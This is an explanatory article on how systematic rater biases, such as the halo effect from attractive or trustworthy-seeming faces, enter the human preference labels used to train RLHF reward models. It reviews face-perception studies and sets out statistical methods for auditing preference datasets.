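# Systematic bias in the human preference ratings used to train reward models, and how to detect it

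## How preference ratings become a reward model, and what counts as bias in them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to another model's output, such as a chatbot's answer or an image generator's picture. The score predicts how well people would like that output compared with others. Developers build reward models because nobody has managed to write a formula for a helpful answer or a good picture, but most people can compare two and pick the better one. Developers collect many such choices, fit the reward model to them, and train the generating model (the policy) to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

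Raters, the people who compare the outputs, do not always judge what they were asked to judge. A rater asked about accuracy may pick the answer that sounds more confident, and one asked about image quality may pick the picture with the prettier face. If enough raters share such a preference, the reward model learns it along with quality, and nothing in the labels separates the two.

### From the rater's screen to the score

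Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this method up to deep neural networks and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted a second or two, and the average comparison took three to five seconds. A contractor could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say they could not be compared, in which case the pair was excluded from the data.

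The steps are much the same for two portraits, A and B, that an image generator has made from one prompt. The rater's task is to choose the image of higher fidelity, meaning the one with fewer visible flaws and more convincing detail. When the rater clicks on A, the dataset gains a record, called the preference label, containing the prompt, the two images and the fact that A won.

A preference label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer or whether that answer is correct. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Some projects ask for a graded judgement, such as on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that developers have still reduced the grades to a binary signal for training the reward model.

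To turn labels into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each output has a score r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equivalently, the score difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds that A wins. Suppose 100 raters see the two portraits and 60 choose A. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the logarithm of that is about 0.41, so A should score about 0.41 higher than B. An even split gives a difference of 0, a 75% preference gives 1.10, and a 90% preference gives 2.20. Only the difference between scores affects the fit, so scores of 0.41 and 0 fit the data as well as 7.41 and 7. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

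Training finds these score differences by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. For the 60–40 split, the total loss is 69.3 at a score difference of 0, 71.3 at a difference of 1, and 67.3, the minimum, at a difference of 0.41. The fitted difference therefore depends on the raters' choices, regardless of why they made them. A reward model also computes its scores from the content of the outputs, so it applies what it has learned to new ones. If the winning portraits in thousands of pairs tend to share smooth skin or a young face, those features can raise the scores of pictures that no rater has seen.

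Christiano and colleagues used the scores to train their agents, by reinforcement learning, to maximise the predicted reward while new comparisons kept coming in. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) lists several other uses for image generators: steering the generation of a single picture, finetuning the generator, filtering datasets, and measuring which of two generators is better. A developer can also have the policy produce several outputs and keep the one with the highest score. All of these uses favour whatever raises the score, and optimisation can enlarge a small difference in the labels into a visible one in the outputs.

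### Bias relative to a target quality

Whether a choice counts as biased depends on the target quality, meaning what the rating is supposed to measure, such as accuracy, image fidelity, or success at a task. A systematic bias is a shift in ratings that has a consistent direction and that the target quality does not explain.

A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the definition concrete. Let q stand for an output's target quality and z for the strength of some impression it makes, such as attractiveness. Suppose raters choose as follows:

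log-odds of choosing A = (q_A − q_B) + b × (z_A − z_B)

The number b measures how much an impression z sways raters between outputs of equal quality. If b is zero, the fitted score recovers the target quality q. Otherwise, it is q + bz, and the reward model rewards the impression as well. For example, if two portraits have identical fidelity but one is a full unit more attractive, raters would choose the more attractive one 60% of the time at b = 0.41. The number b differs from the plain correlation between an impression and winning, because confident answers might be more accurate on average, and then they would win more often even if raters cared only about accuracy.

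The same choice can therefore be a mistake in one dataset and correct in another, because large image-comparison datasets give raters very different instructions. Mannering and colleagues quote the Pick-a-Pic instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." Raters for ImageRewardDB were told to rank images by how well they match the text, by fidelity and by harmlessness. Under a fidelity instruction, a rater who always picks the more attractive face makes an error whenever the other image is as sharp and as convincing. Under the Pick-a-Pic instruction, the same habit is arguably not an error, since raters were asked for their personal preference. It becomes a problem if someone later trains a reward model on those labels and uses its score as a measure of image quality.

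Bias is harder to define when the instructions mix several criteria. The instructions for the Human Preference Dataset (HPD) combine personal aesthetic appeal, match to the text and image quality. Its labels therefore have no single target, and an auditor has to choose one before defining bias. Even a clear instruction does not fully determine how raters judge. When Mannering and colleagues asked one group about fidelity and another about aesthetics, both groups favoured faces they found attractive, though the fidelity group did so less.

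### Random error, disagreement and bias

A 60–40 split in favor of image A can have several causes, and only some of them call for a correction. Image A may be slightly better, or raters may be careless, have different tastes, or share a preference unrelated to the question.

Carelessness, such as a slip of the mouse or a lapse of attention, produces random error. Random answers pull every split towards 50–50, which shrinks the measured difference but on average does not reverse it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers completely at random. Under that assumption, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 0.45 instead of 0.41.

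Raters can disagree on questions of taste without any of them being wrong. If 60 raters like warm colours and 40 like cool ones, the Bradley–Terry fit returns the same 0.41 it would give for 100 people who each waver between the two images. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual assumption as one stable preference with noise around it, and they review research that treats variation between raters as information worth keeping. Showing the same pair to the same raters twice helps to distinguish settled disagreement from wavering, since people with settled tastes will mostly repeat their choice and people who waver will not. Legitimate disagreement can still cause bias if the ratings are meant to reflect the eventual users' tastes and the pool of raters contains too many people who prefer warm colours.

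Collecting more labels averages out random error but not systematic bias. Suppose A and B have equal fidelity, so that raters who judged fidelity alone would split evenly, but A shows the more attractive face. The table compares raters who make only random errors with raters who also favour the attractive face, which adds ten percentage points to A's share. Each range is one standard error either side of the expected share, which covers about two-thirds of repeated samples.

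| Labels on the pair | A's share, random error only | A's share, with a 10-point lean |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40–60% | 50–70% |
| 100 | 45–55% | 55–65% |
| 2,500 | 49–51% | 59–61% |
| 10,000 | 49.5–50.5% | 59.5–60.5% |

Collecting more labels reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, but it doesn't reduce bias. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, but each rater has a 60% chance of choosing A. With 25 labels, the preference for A could be due to chance. With 10,000, the fitted reward for A is about 0.41 higher than for B, with little uncertainty, although the true difference is zero. Majority voting, a common way to clean up labels, makes the bias worse here. A majority of 25 independent raters picks A about 85% of the time, and a majority of 101 picks A about 98% of the time.

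A dataset can be biased even when only some of its raters are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through a case in which 20% of the labels come from raters whose choices have shifted by 15 percentage points. This shifts the whole dataset by 3 points, so a pair that should tie splits 53–47 and the fitted score difference goes from 0 to about 0.12. Their paper presents a hypothesis about raters working under stress, and its numbers are illustrative, not measured from real raters, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share.

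### The halo effect

Raters can share a bias for reasons unrelated to the outputs, such as a habit of clicking on the left-hand image. The biases that matter most for a reward model come from the outputs themselves, and psychologists have been studying one of these, the halo effect, for a century. In the halo effect, one favourable impression raises judgements of unrelated qualities. *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (Thorndike, 1920) described ratings of employees at two large industrial corporations. Estimates of the same man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly and very evenly, although one would expect some of these traits to go together more closely than others. Thorndike inferred that raters thought of a man as generally good or generally inferior and let that feeling influence every separate judgement.

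Physical attractiveness became its most famous case. In *Stereotyping Based on Physical Attractiveness* (1990), Dion recalls wondering whether looks might shape beliefs about a person's "less immediately observable characteristics". In a 1972 experiment by Dion, Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Walster, students judged people from college yearbook photographs. They credited the attractive people with more socially desirable personalities and expected them to do better on most of the life outcomes in the questionnaire. Dion later interpreted the literature more narrowly, with looks mattering most for beliefs about social ease and competence.

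Nisbett and Wilson (1977) objected in *The Halo Effect* that correlations like Thorndike's cannot prove that one judgement alters another, because pleasant people might really be better looking on average. So they filmed the same college instructor twice, once acting warm and once cold, and showed each of 118 students one of the two films. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing. When another group watched the films without sound, the difference in appearance and mannerisms almost disappeared, so it had come from what he said. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a beauty filter for a similar purpose in *What is beautiful is still good*. Their 2,748 participants rated photographs of 462 people, with and without the filter, and no participant saw both versions of the same person. The filtered versions got higher ratings for intelligence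 and trustworthiness, which a real difference between the people cannot explain.

Not every study finds that people generally seen as attractive make better impressions. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?* (Tissera, Lydon and Human, 2022), a study of 547 participants, found no significant link, but perceivers did form more positive impressions of people they themselves found attractive. This suggests that an audit should ask each rater how attractive they find an output, in addition to using an average attractiveness label from another source.

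The halo effect is a likely problem in preference data because many target qualities are hard to check. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish two versions of it. In the weak version, people know little about an attribute and guess it from their general impression. They count the 1972 attractiveness study as an example, since people can learn almost nothing about personality from a photograph. A rater with a few seconds per comparison is often in the same position, because checking the accuracy of a long medical answer takes research, while its tone is obvious immediately. In the strong version, the impression changes judgements that people have enough information to make properly. Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students graded an essay higher when they believed an attractive woman had written it, and the gap was especially large when the essay was poor. Those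 students could read the whole essay, so giving raters more information may reduce the halo effect without eliminating it.

Asking raters whether an impression swayed them will not help much. Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked said that their liking for the instructor had not affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe that his looks and accent had made them dislike him, when the influence ran the other way. An auditor also should not assume that every halo is false. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a pilot study of interview ratings, separates valid from invalid halo. It cites earlier work by Murphy and colleagues, who warned that controlling for halo sometimes does more harm than good, because a general impression can be a reasonable guide to the specific quality.

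An audit follows the data from the rating instructions to the trained reward model. The auditor first writes down the target quality and compares it with the instruction that raters actually saw, then tests the existing labels for signs that an impression the outputs give predicts which one wins. Next, the auditor runs an experiment with outputs that match in quality but differ in that impression, then checks the raters and their working conditions. The auditor tests the trained reward model before trying a correction, then repeats the tests.

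## What studies of face images show about trust, authenticity and attractiveness

Before testing a dataset for bias, an auditor has to decide which impressions to look for. Psychologists have measured three in studies of face images: how trustworthy a face seems, how attractive it seems, and how far raters believe it shows a real person (its perceived authenticity). Participants mostly rated faces one at a time or said whether each was real, and none of the researchers used the answers to train a reward model. An auditor can learn from the results which impressions differ between images and how they relate to each other, but not how often an impression changes which image a rater picks as better.

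### Trust and realism can come apart

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, compared photographs of real people with faces from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one neural network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real photographs, until the second can no longer do so. According to Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing*, the researchers matched 400 real faces to 400 synthetic ones and asked 315 people to sort 128 of them into real and fake. Average accuracy was 48.2%, no better than chance. Another 219 people received training and feedback but reached only about 59%. A third group of 223 people rated trustworthiness from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy) and gave the synthetic faces an average of 4.82 and the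 real faces 4.48, the opposite of what Nightingale had expected.

Overall accuracy near 50% can hide consistent errors. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) split the sorting data by the race of the face. Participants judged 69.5% of the White synthetic faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White photographs. For all other faces, the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%. So participants were right about 41% of the time on White faces and 50% on the rest. White faces made up a quarter of the set, so overall accuracy was about 48%. Miller and colleagues suspect the cause is the GAN's training images, about 69% of which showed White people.

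In *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, McGuire, Bohacek and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. They reused the real and GAN faces from the 2022 study and added 400 diffusion faces from Adobe Firefly, a commercial image generator. According to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*, 169 participants classified 96 faces each as real or synthetic and were right 58.4% of the time. The participants found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. A new group then rated trustworthiness on the same seven-point scale.

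| Source of the face | Average trust, Nightingale and Farid | Average trust, McGuire and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 4.48 | 4.03 |
| GAN | 4.82 | 4.36 |
| Diffusion model | not included | 4.70 |

The gap between GAN faces and photographs is almost the same in both studies, at 0.34 and 0.33 points, even though the later raters scored both kinds of face about 0.45 points lower. It therefore makes sense to compare ratings within a study, but not averages across studies. Both studies used faces from the same collection, so their agreement is better evidence about these particular faces than about GAN faces in general.

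Raters trusted the diffusion faces most, even though these looked less real than the GAN faces. McGuire suggests that judgements of realism and trustworthiness may depend on different psychological mechanisms. Whatever the cause, one judgement cannot safely stand in for the other. A developer who wanted the more photorealistic of these two generators but asked raters which faces they trust would choose the diffusion model, which is the less realistic one. A researcher studying online fraud who measured only how often each generator's faces pass as real would conclude that the GAN faces are more dangerous, although people trust the diffusion faces more.

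These results are averages over whole sets of faces, and different people judged trust and realism. Among faces from a single generator, the more realistic ones may well be trusted more. An auditor who wants to use trust as a proxy for realism should therefore collect both judgements on the same images and check how they relate within each generator as well as between generators.

### Does looking average explain the trust ratings?

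One common explanation for the trust gap is that synthetic faces look more average. It draws on face-space theory, which treats each face as a point in a many-dimensional space, with typical faces near the centre and distinctive ones further out. A generator trained on many photographs may favour the most common features, so its faces would fall near the centre. People might then trust these faces more because they seem familiar.

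Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested this with the 1,200 faces and the ratings from McGuire and colleagues. Software located 478 landmarks on each face, such as points along the eyes and jaw, and aligned the faces for position, size and rotation. The researchers averaged the real faces in each of eight groups (men and women from four racial groups) to get a prototype for each group. They defined a face's averageness as how close its landmarks were to its group's prototype.

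Synthetic faces were more average than real ones, with no significant difference between GAN and diffusion faces. But averageness did not predict whether participants classified a face correctly in any of the 24 combinations of source, race and gender. Similarly, Miller and colleagues found that ratings of how much a face would stand out in a crowd did not predict whether other people judged the face human.

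Trust rose with averageness in 10 of the 24 groups, fell in one (real photographs of East Asian men) and showed no significant trend in the other 13. It rose in five of the eight GAN groups, three of the eight diffusion groups and two of the eight groups of real faces. The steepest rise was among GAN images of White women, where trust increased by 0.66 points for each standard deviation of averageness. About one of 24 tests at the 5% level would be significant by chance, so the overall pattern is probably not due to chance. However, only five of the eleven significant trends would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests.

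Even where trust rises with averageness, the effect seems too small to explain the 0.33-point trust gap between GAN and real faces. GAN faces were about half a standard deviation more average than real ones. The eight GAN trends show a mean rise in trust of 0.29 points per standard deviation, which would account for about 0.15 points of the gap. The mean trend among real faces is 0.07, which would account for about 0.03. Averageness also cannot explain why raters trusted diffusion faces 0.34 points more than GAN faces, because the two were about equally average.

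These rough calculations apply only to the geometry of the face. The landmarks leave out skin texture, hair, clothing and background, any of which could affect trust. Ivory and Nightingale also mention happiness and femininity as cues that their model omits. An auditor who finds that raters favour one generator's faces should record features like these before attributing the preference to averageness.

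### Attractiveness and perceived authenticity

Synthetic faces also tend to be rated more attractive than photographs. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) gave 27 image generators prompts that mentioned a person's job, sex and ethnic or national group but not their looks. They asked 550 adults in the United States to rate the attractiveness of 1,374 generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. Photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. The researchers note that developers tune generators towards images users find appealing, which is one reason to expect this result, but their audit could not isolate the cause.

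Automated attractiveness scores sometimes disagreed with the human ratings, and the correlation between them was only 0.48 to 0.61. Across three versions of the image generator Midjourney, the lead of generated faces over photographs shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on the primary automated measure but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in human ratings. An audit that scores attractiveness with software alone could therefore report that a bias is shrinking when it is growing in human ratings.

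If synthetic faces are more attractive, raters could use attractiveness as a weak clue that a face is synthetic, and Miller and colleagues found that they did. In their own experiment, 124 White adults from the United States each judged 50 GAN faces and 50 photographs, all of White people. They judged 65.9% of the GAN faces and 51.1% of the photographs to be human. Another 610 people, who did not know that any faces were synthetic, each rated the faces on one of 14 attributes. The researchers then used the average ratings to predict how often people judged each face to be human.

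Attractive faces were judged human less often. A face one standard deviation more attractive than another, but equal on the other 13 attributes, scored 0.27 standard deviations lower on the share of "human" judgements. Smooth skin also counted against a face (−0.61), while good proportions (0.67), eyes that looked alive (0.37) and familiarity (0.20) counted in its favour. Participants were right to treat attractiveness as a sign of a synthetic face, but they wrongly took good proportions and familiarity as signs of a human one, when both were stronger in the GAN faces. A computer model given the same 14 ratings classified 94% of the faces correctly, so participants could see the information they needed but weighed it badly. Those who made the most errors on GAN faces also tended to be more confident.

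Makowski, Te and colleagues (2025), in *Too beautiful to be fake*, found the opposite relationship between attractiveness and perceived authenticity. They recruited 150 people online and analysed the answers of 145. All 109 images showed real people with neutral expressions. Participants saw each image for half a second and rated how attractive, good-looking, trustworthy and familiar the person seemed. After these ratings, the researchers told them, falsely, that about half of the images were AI-generated. Participants then saw every face again and marked a point on a line between "fake" and "real". On average, they called 44% of the faces fake.

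The researchers split each mark into a verdict (real or fake) and a confidence score (the mark's distance from the midpoint). They analysed verdicts with logistic mixed models, which are regressions for yes-or-no outcomes. These models account for some participants calling more faces real than others do, and for some faces looking more real to everyone. The researchers added squared terms so that the relationship could curve. They analysed confidence with mixed beta regressions, which suit outcomes between 0 and 1. The main analysis included only faces that matched the participant's sexual orientation, such as women's faces for heterosexual men.

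Men were more likely to judge a face real the more attractive they found it (p < .001). For women the relationship was U-shaped, with faces more often judged real if they found them very attractive or very unattractive. The pattern in women fits the researchers' hypothesis that a strong reaction makes a face seem real, but the evidence is weaker (p = .011) and does not meet the p < .01 threshold they set for findings to focus on. Separate ratings of how good-looking a face was, as distinct from personal attraction, predicted whether it was judged real only among men.

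Trustworthiness had at most a weak relationship with belief that a face was real, and only among women. The paper gives p = .0054, but the test statistic of 1.93 corresponds to about .054 and the confidence interval includes zero, so the printed value is probably a typing error. The researchers also say that their findings do not support a strong link. Familiarity did not predict belief for either sex, although men were more confident when they called a familiar face real. All of these effects are small, and the ratings and the participant's sex together explained about 2% of the variation in verdicts in each model.

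Makowski's and Miller's experiments differ in several ways that could reverse the result.

| | Miller and colleagues | Makowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Half GAN, half real, all White | All real, mostly of mixed heritage |
| Viewing | Until the participant answered | Half a second, at a second viewing |
| Source of attractiveness ratings | A separate group | The same participant, before any mention of AI |
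| Faces analysed | All faces shown | Faces matching the participant's orientation |
| Held constant in the attractiveness model | 13 other attributes | No other ratings |
| Attractive faces | Less often judged human | More often judged real by men, U-shaped for women |

The list of attributes held constant may matter most. Miller's −0.27 is the effect of attractiveness with proportions, symmetry, smooth skin and the other attributes held constant, whereas Makowski's participants were responding to all of these at once. Attractive people usually have well-proportioned faces, and in Miller's model good proportions strongly increase "human" judgements (a coefficient of 0.67). If one face is one standard deviation more attractive than another, half a standard deviation better proportioned and otherwise the same, the predicted difference is −0.27 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about +0.07, so the more attractive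 face would be judged human slightly more often. An auditor who estimates the effect of attractiveness on preference labels will also have to choose which attributes to hold constant, and should report the result with and without controls for the related ones.

The use of GAN faces in only one of the studies could also explain the difference. Miller's participants saw many synthetic faces that were unusually attractive, so they had reason to suspect a flawless face, whereas Makowski's participants saw no GAN faces. Tucciarelli and colleagues (2020), whose work Makowski and colleagues review, also used artificial faces and found that the more attractive ones seemed less real.

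Using a participant's own ratings instead of a group average is a less likely explanation. When Makowski and colleagues repeated the analysis with average attractiveness scores from the image database, men were still more likely to call a face real if it was more attractive. Nobody has yet varied these design choices one at a time, so an auditor should not assume that attractive images will seem either more or less authentic.

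People can find synthetic faces more attractive than real ones and still identify most of them as synthetic. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, showed 54 participants black-and-white faces with the hair and background removed. Participants rated the synthetic faces as more attractive (4.58 against 3.55 on a seven-point scale), but correctly classified about 65% of both the synthetic and the real faces. Two-thirds of participants said they had looked at skin texture and similar surface details.

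### Why the influence may run both ways

People also connect liking with authenticity when they judge art. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether a human or an AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were made by AI. The test then asked for their favourite. Among the 9,152 people who named a favourite and had judged its origin, 76.6% believed that a human had made it, compared with 54.6% of the other participants for the same pictures.

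Chen and colleagues found that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how often each person answered "human" and how often each picture was judged human-made. The difference was positive for all 50 pictures. It was nearly the same for AI-made favourites (21.8 points) as for human-made ones (22.4), so people were not simply recognising good human art. AI had made 55.6% of the favourites. The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take the test, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, so the size of the difference may not be the same for other people or pictures.

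Chen and colleagues offer four explanations. People may enjoy a picture more because they believe a person made it. They may treat their enjoyment as evidence that a person made it. Some other perception, such as a sense that the artist intended something, may make people both like the picture more and believe a person made it. Or people may want their answers to be consistent. Participants chose their favourite after judging the origin of all the pictures, so they could also have picked from those they had already called human.

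To check whether the order of the questions mattered, the researchers reanalysed an experiment by Porter and Machery in which 230 people rated ten poems before guessing who wrote each one. For each extra point a poem received on a seven-point quality scale, the chance of a "human" guess was 11.5 percentage points higher. Readers rated the AI poems higher than the human ones (5.30 against 4.18) and attributed them to humans more often. Because the rating came first, giving a guess about a poem's author could not have influenced its rating. But this does not show that liking a poem led readers to believe a human wrote it, since a reader might suspect AI halfway through a poem and rate it lower for that reason.

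The evidence that belief changes liking is stronger, because experimenters can assign a label at random. Porter and Machery did this with another 466 people. Those who read that named poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than those who read that an AI program had. The poets' fame may explain part of that difference.

According to the review by Makowski and colleagues, Liefooghe and colleagues (2022) found that people trusted real faces less when the faces were labelled artificial. Wang and Nishida (2024) also found lower trust when participants learned that faces were AI-generated. Tucciarelli and colleagues found that telling participants that some faces in a set were AI-generated lowered average trust across the whole set.

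This finding is compatible with that of Nightingale and Farid, whose raters trusted synthetic faces more, if appearance and belief affect trust separately. A synthetic face can look more trustworthy than a photograph and still lose trust once the viewer thinks it is synthetic. Ratings would then depend on what raters know or suspect about the images, so an auditor should find out what the raters were told in the instructions.

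The evidence on whether impressions of a face affect belief that it is real is mostly correlational. Makowski and colleagues collected the attractiveness ratings before they mentioned AI, so the question about fakes could not have influenced those ratings. However, they did not alter the faces, and attractive photographs may differ from unattractive ones in lighting or sharpness. In a better test, researchers would change how attractive the same face looks and then ask participants whether it is real. They could use the beauty filter that Gulati and colleagues used, but such filters often smooth the skin, which made faces seem less human in Miller's experiment. The researchers would therefore need to alter attractiveness and skin texture separately.

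Existing preference labels are also harder to analyze because attractiveness and perceived authenticity can influence each other. If attractiveness makes a picture seem authentic, and raters prefer authentic pictures, then a model that holds perceived authenticity constant will underestimate the total effect of attractiveness. If perceived authenticity instead makes a face seem attractive, a model that omits it will overestimate the effect of attractiveness. A single set of ratings is not enough to determine which is happening.

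### From an impression to a preference label

Some of these effects may disappear when raters compare two images, because only the difference between their Bradley–Terry scores matters. If raters know that a generator made both images, any general distrust of AI images lowers both scores equally and cancels out. This distrust affects comparisons only when one image looks more artificial than the other, or when the dataset mixes generated images with photographs. Attractiveness still affects comparisons, because two images from the same prompt can easily differ in it.

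Earlier images in a session can also affect later judgements. Alvero and colleagues ran a hiring experiment in which 570 people rated job applicants. Some participants saw profiles of real people mixed with profiles that had AI-generated faces, which earlier raters had found highly attractive. They rated the real applicants 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness than participants who saw only real faces did, and advanced 72.5% of them to an interview, compared with 77.4% in the other group. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The AI faces differed from the real ones in more than attractiveness, so the cause is uncertain. This kind of drop would remain in ratings of single images, but would cancel out in a comparison if it affected both images equally.

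The same experiment suggests that a large difference in attractiveness may produce only a small difference in trust. In earlier ratings, the AI faces averaged 5.75 for attractiveness and the real faces 2.99. Applicants with AI faces scored only 0.13 points higher on trustworthiness, a barely significant difference (p = .047). Participants also saw each applicant's written qualifications, which may have reduced the face's influence.

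An impression also has to affect the judgement raters were asked to make. Mannering and colleagues found that raters favoured attractive faces even when judging fidelity, which comes closer to testing this than any study of trust ratings. The size of the effect is unknown for trust, but an invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose each point of trustworthiness adds 0.2 to the log-odds that a rater picks an image as the one of higher fidelity. The 0.34-point gap between GAN faces and photographs would then add 0.068, and raters would pick the GAN face 51.7% of the time when fidelity was equal. An auditor would need about 6,800 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias at the usual 5% significance level.

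## Statistical tests on an existing preference dataset

An auditor with a finished dataset can test whether outputs that make a stronger impression win more often than their quality explains. The labels record only which output won, so the auditor has to score every output on each impression and, if possible, on the target quality, then compare the scores within each pair.

### Choosing and scoring the impressions

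The auditor should write down which impressions to test before looking at the results. If none of twenty impressions has a real effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. For portraits, the face studies suggest starting with trustworthiness, attractiveness and perceived authenticity. Each added impression raises the standard of evidence for all of them, so the list should include only impressions that could plausibly affect the rater's choice.

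People who took no part in the original comparisons then score the outputs one at a time, without knowing which ones won. Mannering and colleagues list as a limitation of their own study that the same participants ranked faces and then rated their attractiveness. A participant who has put a face first may then rate it as more attractive. Tissera and colleagues' results suggest that a rater's own impression matters more than a stranger's, but an auditor would need to collect the rater's impression in a separate session, and the raters of an old dataset often can't be contacted.

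It also helps to have different people score different attributes. *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes 2,400 generated images that participants rated for quality (such as brightness, colour and clarity), authenticity (how natural the image looks) and match to the prompt. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) analysed 25 participants' ratings of 1,367 of these images, excluding those whose prompts called for unrealistic content, such as illustrations. Average quality and average authenticity correlated at 0.84.

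That correlation is suspiciously high given how noisy the averages were. The reliability of an average score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between outputs, which other raters would also find. Re Depaolini and Hasson estimated it by splitting the participants into two halves, correlating the halves' averages and adjusting for the size of the full group. They got 0.76 for quality and 0.67 for authenticity. If the errors in the two averages were independent, their correlation could not exceed √(0.76 × 0.67), or about 0.71. The same people gave both ratings, so a likely explanation is that someone who happened to like a picture rated it higher on both scales.

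Reliability also determines how many raters the auditor needs. If one rater's score has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The reliability of 0.67 for 25 people therefore implies about 0.08 for a single authenticity rating. Five raters would reach 0.29, and it would take about 50 to reach 0.80. A small pilot can show whether other impressions need fewer. Before averaging, the auditor can subtract each rater's mean score and divide by that rater's standard deviation, as Wang and colleagues did, so that generous and strict raters count equally.

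### Counting how often the stronger impression wins

The auditor next subtracts output B's score from output A's in each pair and counts how often raters chose the output with the higher score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports this count for 2,500 pairs of chatbot answers from the training data of several reward models. Raters chose the answer with list-style formatting in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one contained it. The count excludes pairs in which both answers or neither had the feature, so it can cover far fewer pairs than the full dataset. A rate of 54.4% is significant at the 5% level only if the auditor has at least about 500 independent pairs that differ in jargon.

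If the impression has a numerical score, the auditor should also count separately for small, medium and large gaps between the two responses' scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an impression that adds 0.2 to the log-odds per point gives a win rate of 55% at a gap of one point, 60% at two and 65% at three. A win rate that stays flat as the gap grows suggests that something other than the impression is responsible, or that the scores are poor.

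Suppose an auditor has 2,000 pairs of portraits matched on fidelity, and the more trustworthy-seeming portrait wins in 1,120 of them, or 56%. If seeming trustworthy made no difference, those portraits would win 1,000 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 22.4. The actual result is 120 wins, or about 5.4 standard deviations, above that average, which would almost never happen by chance.

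That calculation treats the 2,000 choices as independent, but they came from 40 raters who each judged 50 pairs. If some raters lean strongly towards trustworthy faces and others do not, a rater's fiftieth choice adds less information than a choice by someone new. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in choices that lies between raters. At ρ = 0.05, the raters' underlying rates of choosing the more trustworthy portrait have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so roughly two-thirds of raters have rates between 45% and 67%.

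The design effect converts this correlation into a loss of information. For n judgements per rater, it is:

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here D = 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 2,000 choices carry about as much information as 2,000 / 3.45, or 580, independent ones, and z falls by a factor of √3.45 to about 2.9 (p ≈ 0.004). The estimate is still 56%, but its 95% confidence interval widens from about 54–58% to about 52–60%. The result depends heavily on ρ.

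| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective comparisons | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2,000 | 5.4 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | 1,342 | 4.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | 580 | 2.9 |
| 0.10 | 5.90 | 339 | 2.2 |
| 0.20 | 10.80 | 185 | 1.6 |

An auditor with rater IDs can estimate ρ from the spread of the raters' observed rates. With 50 choices per rater, the standard deviation of those rates would be 7 percentage points from chance alone and 13 points at ρ = 0.05. Developers who are still collecting data can reduce the problem by dividing the choices among more raters. If 200 people judged 10 pairs each, the design effect would be 1.45 and z would be 4.5 for the same 2,000 choices.

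Different raters' judgements can also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the design effect to groups of raters who work for the same vendor under the same conditions. In their illustration, 1,000 people in groups of 200 each give one judgement. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 judgements are worth about 48 independent ones. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so an auditor who knows each rater's vendor or team should estimate the correlation within those groups too. Both kinds of correlation make the estimated average less certain but do not remove any bias from it.

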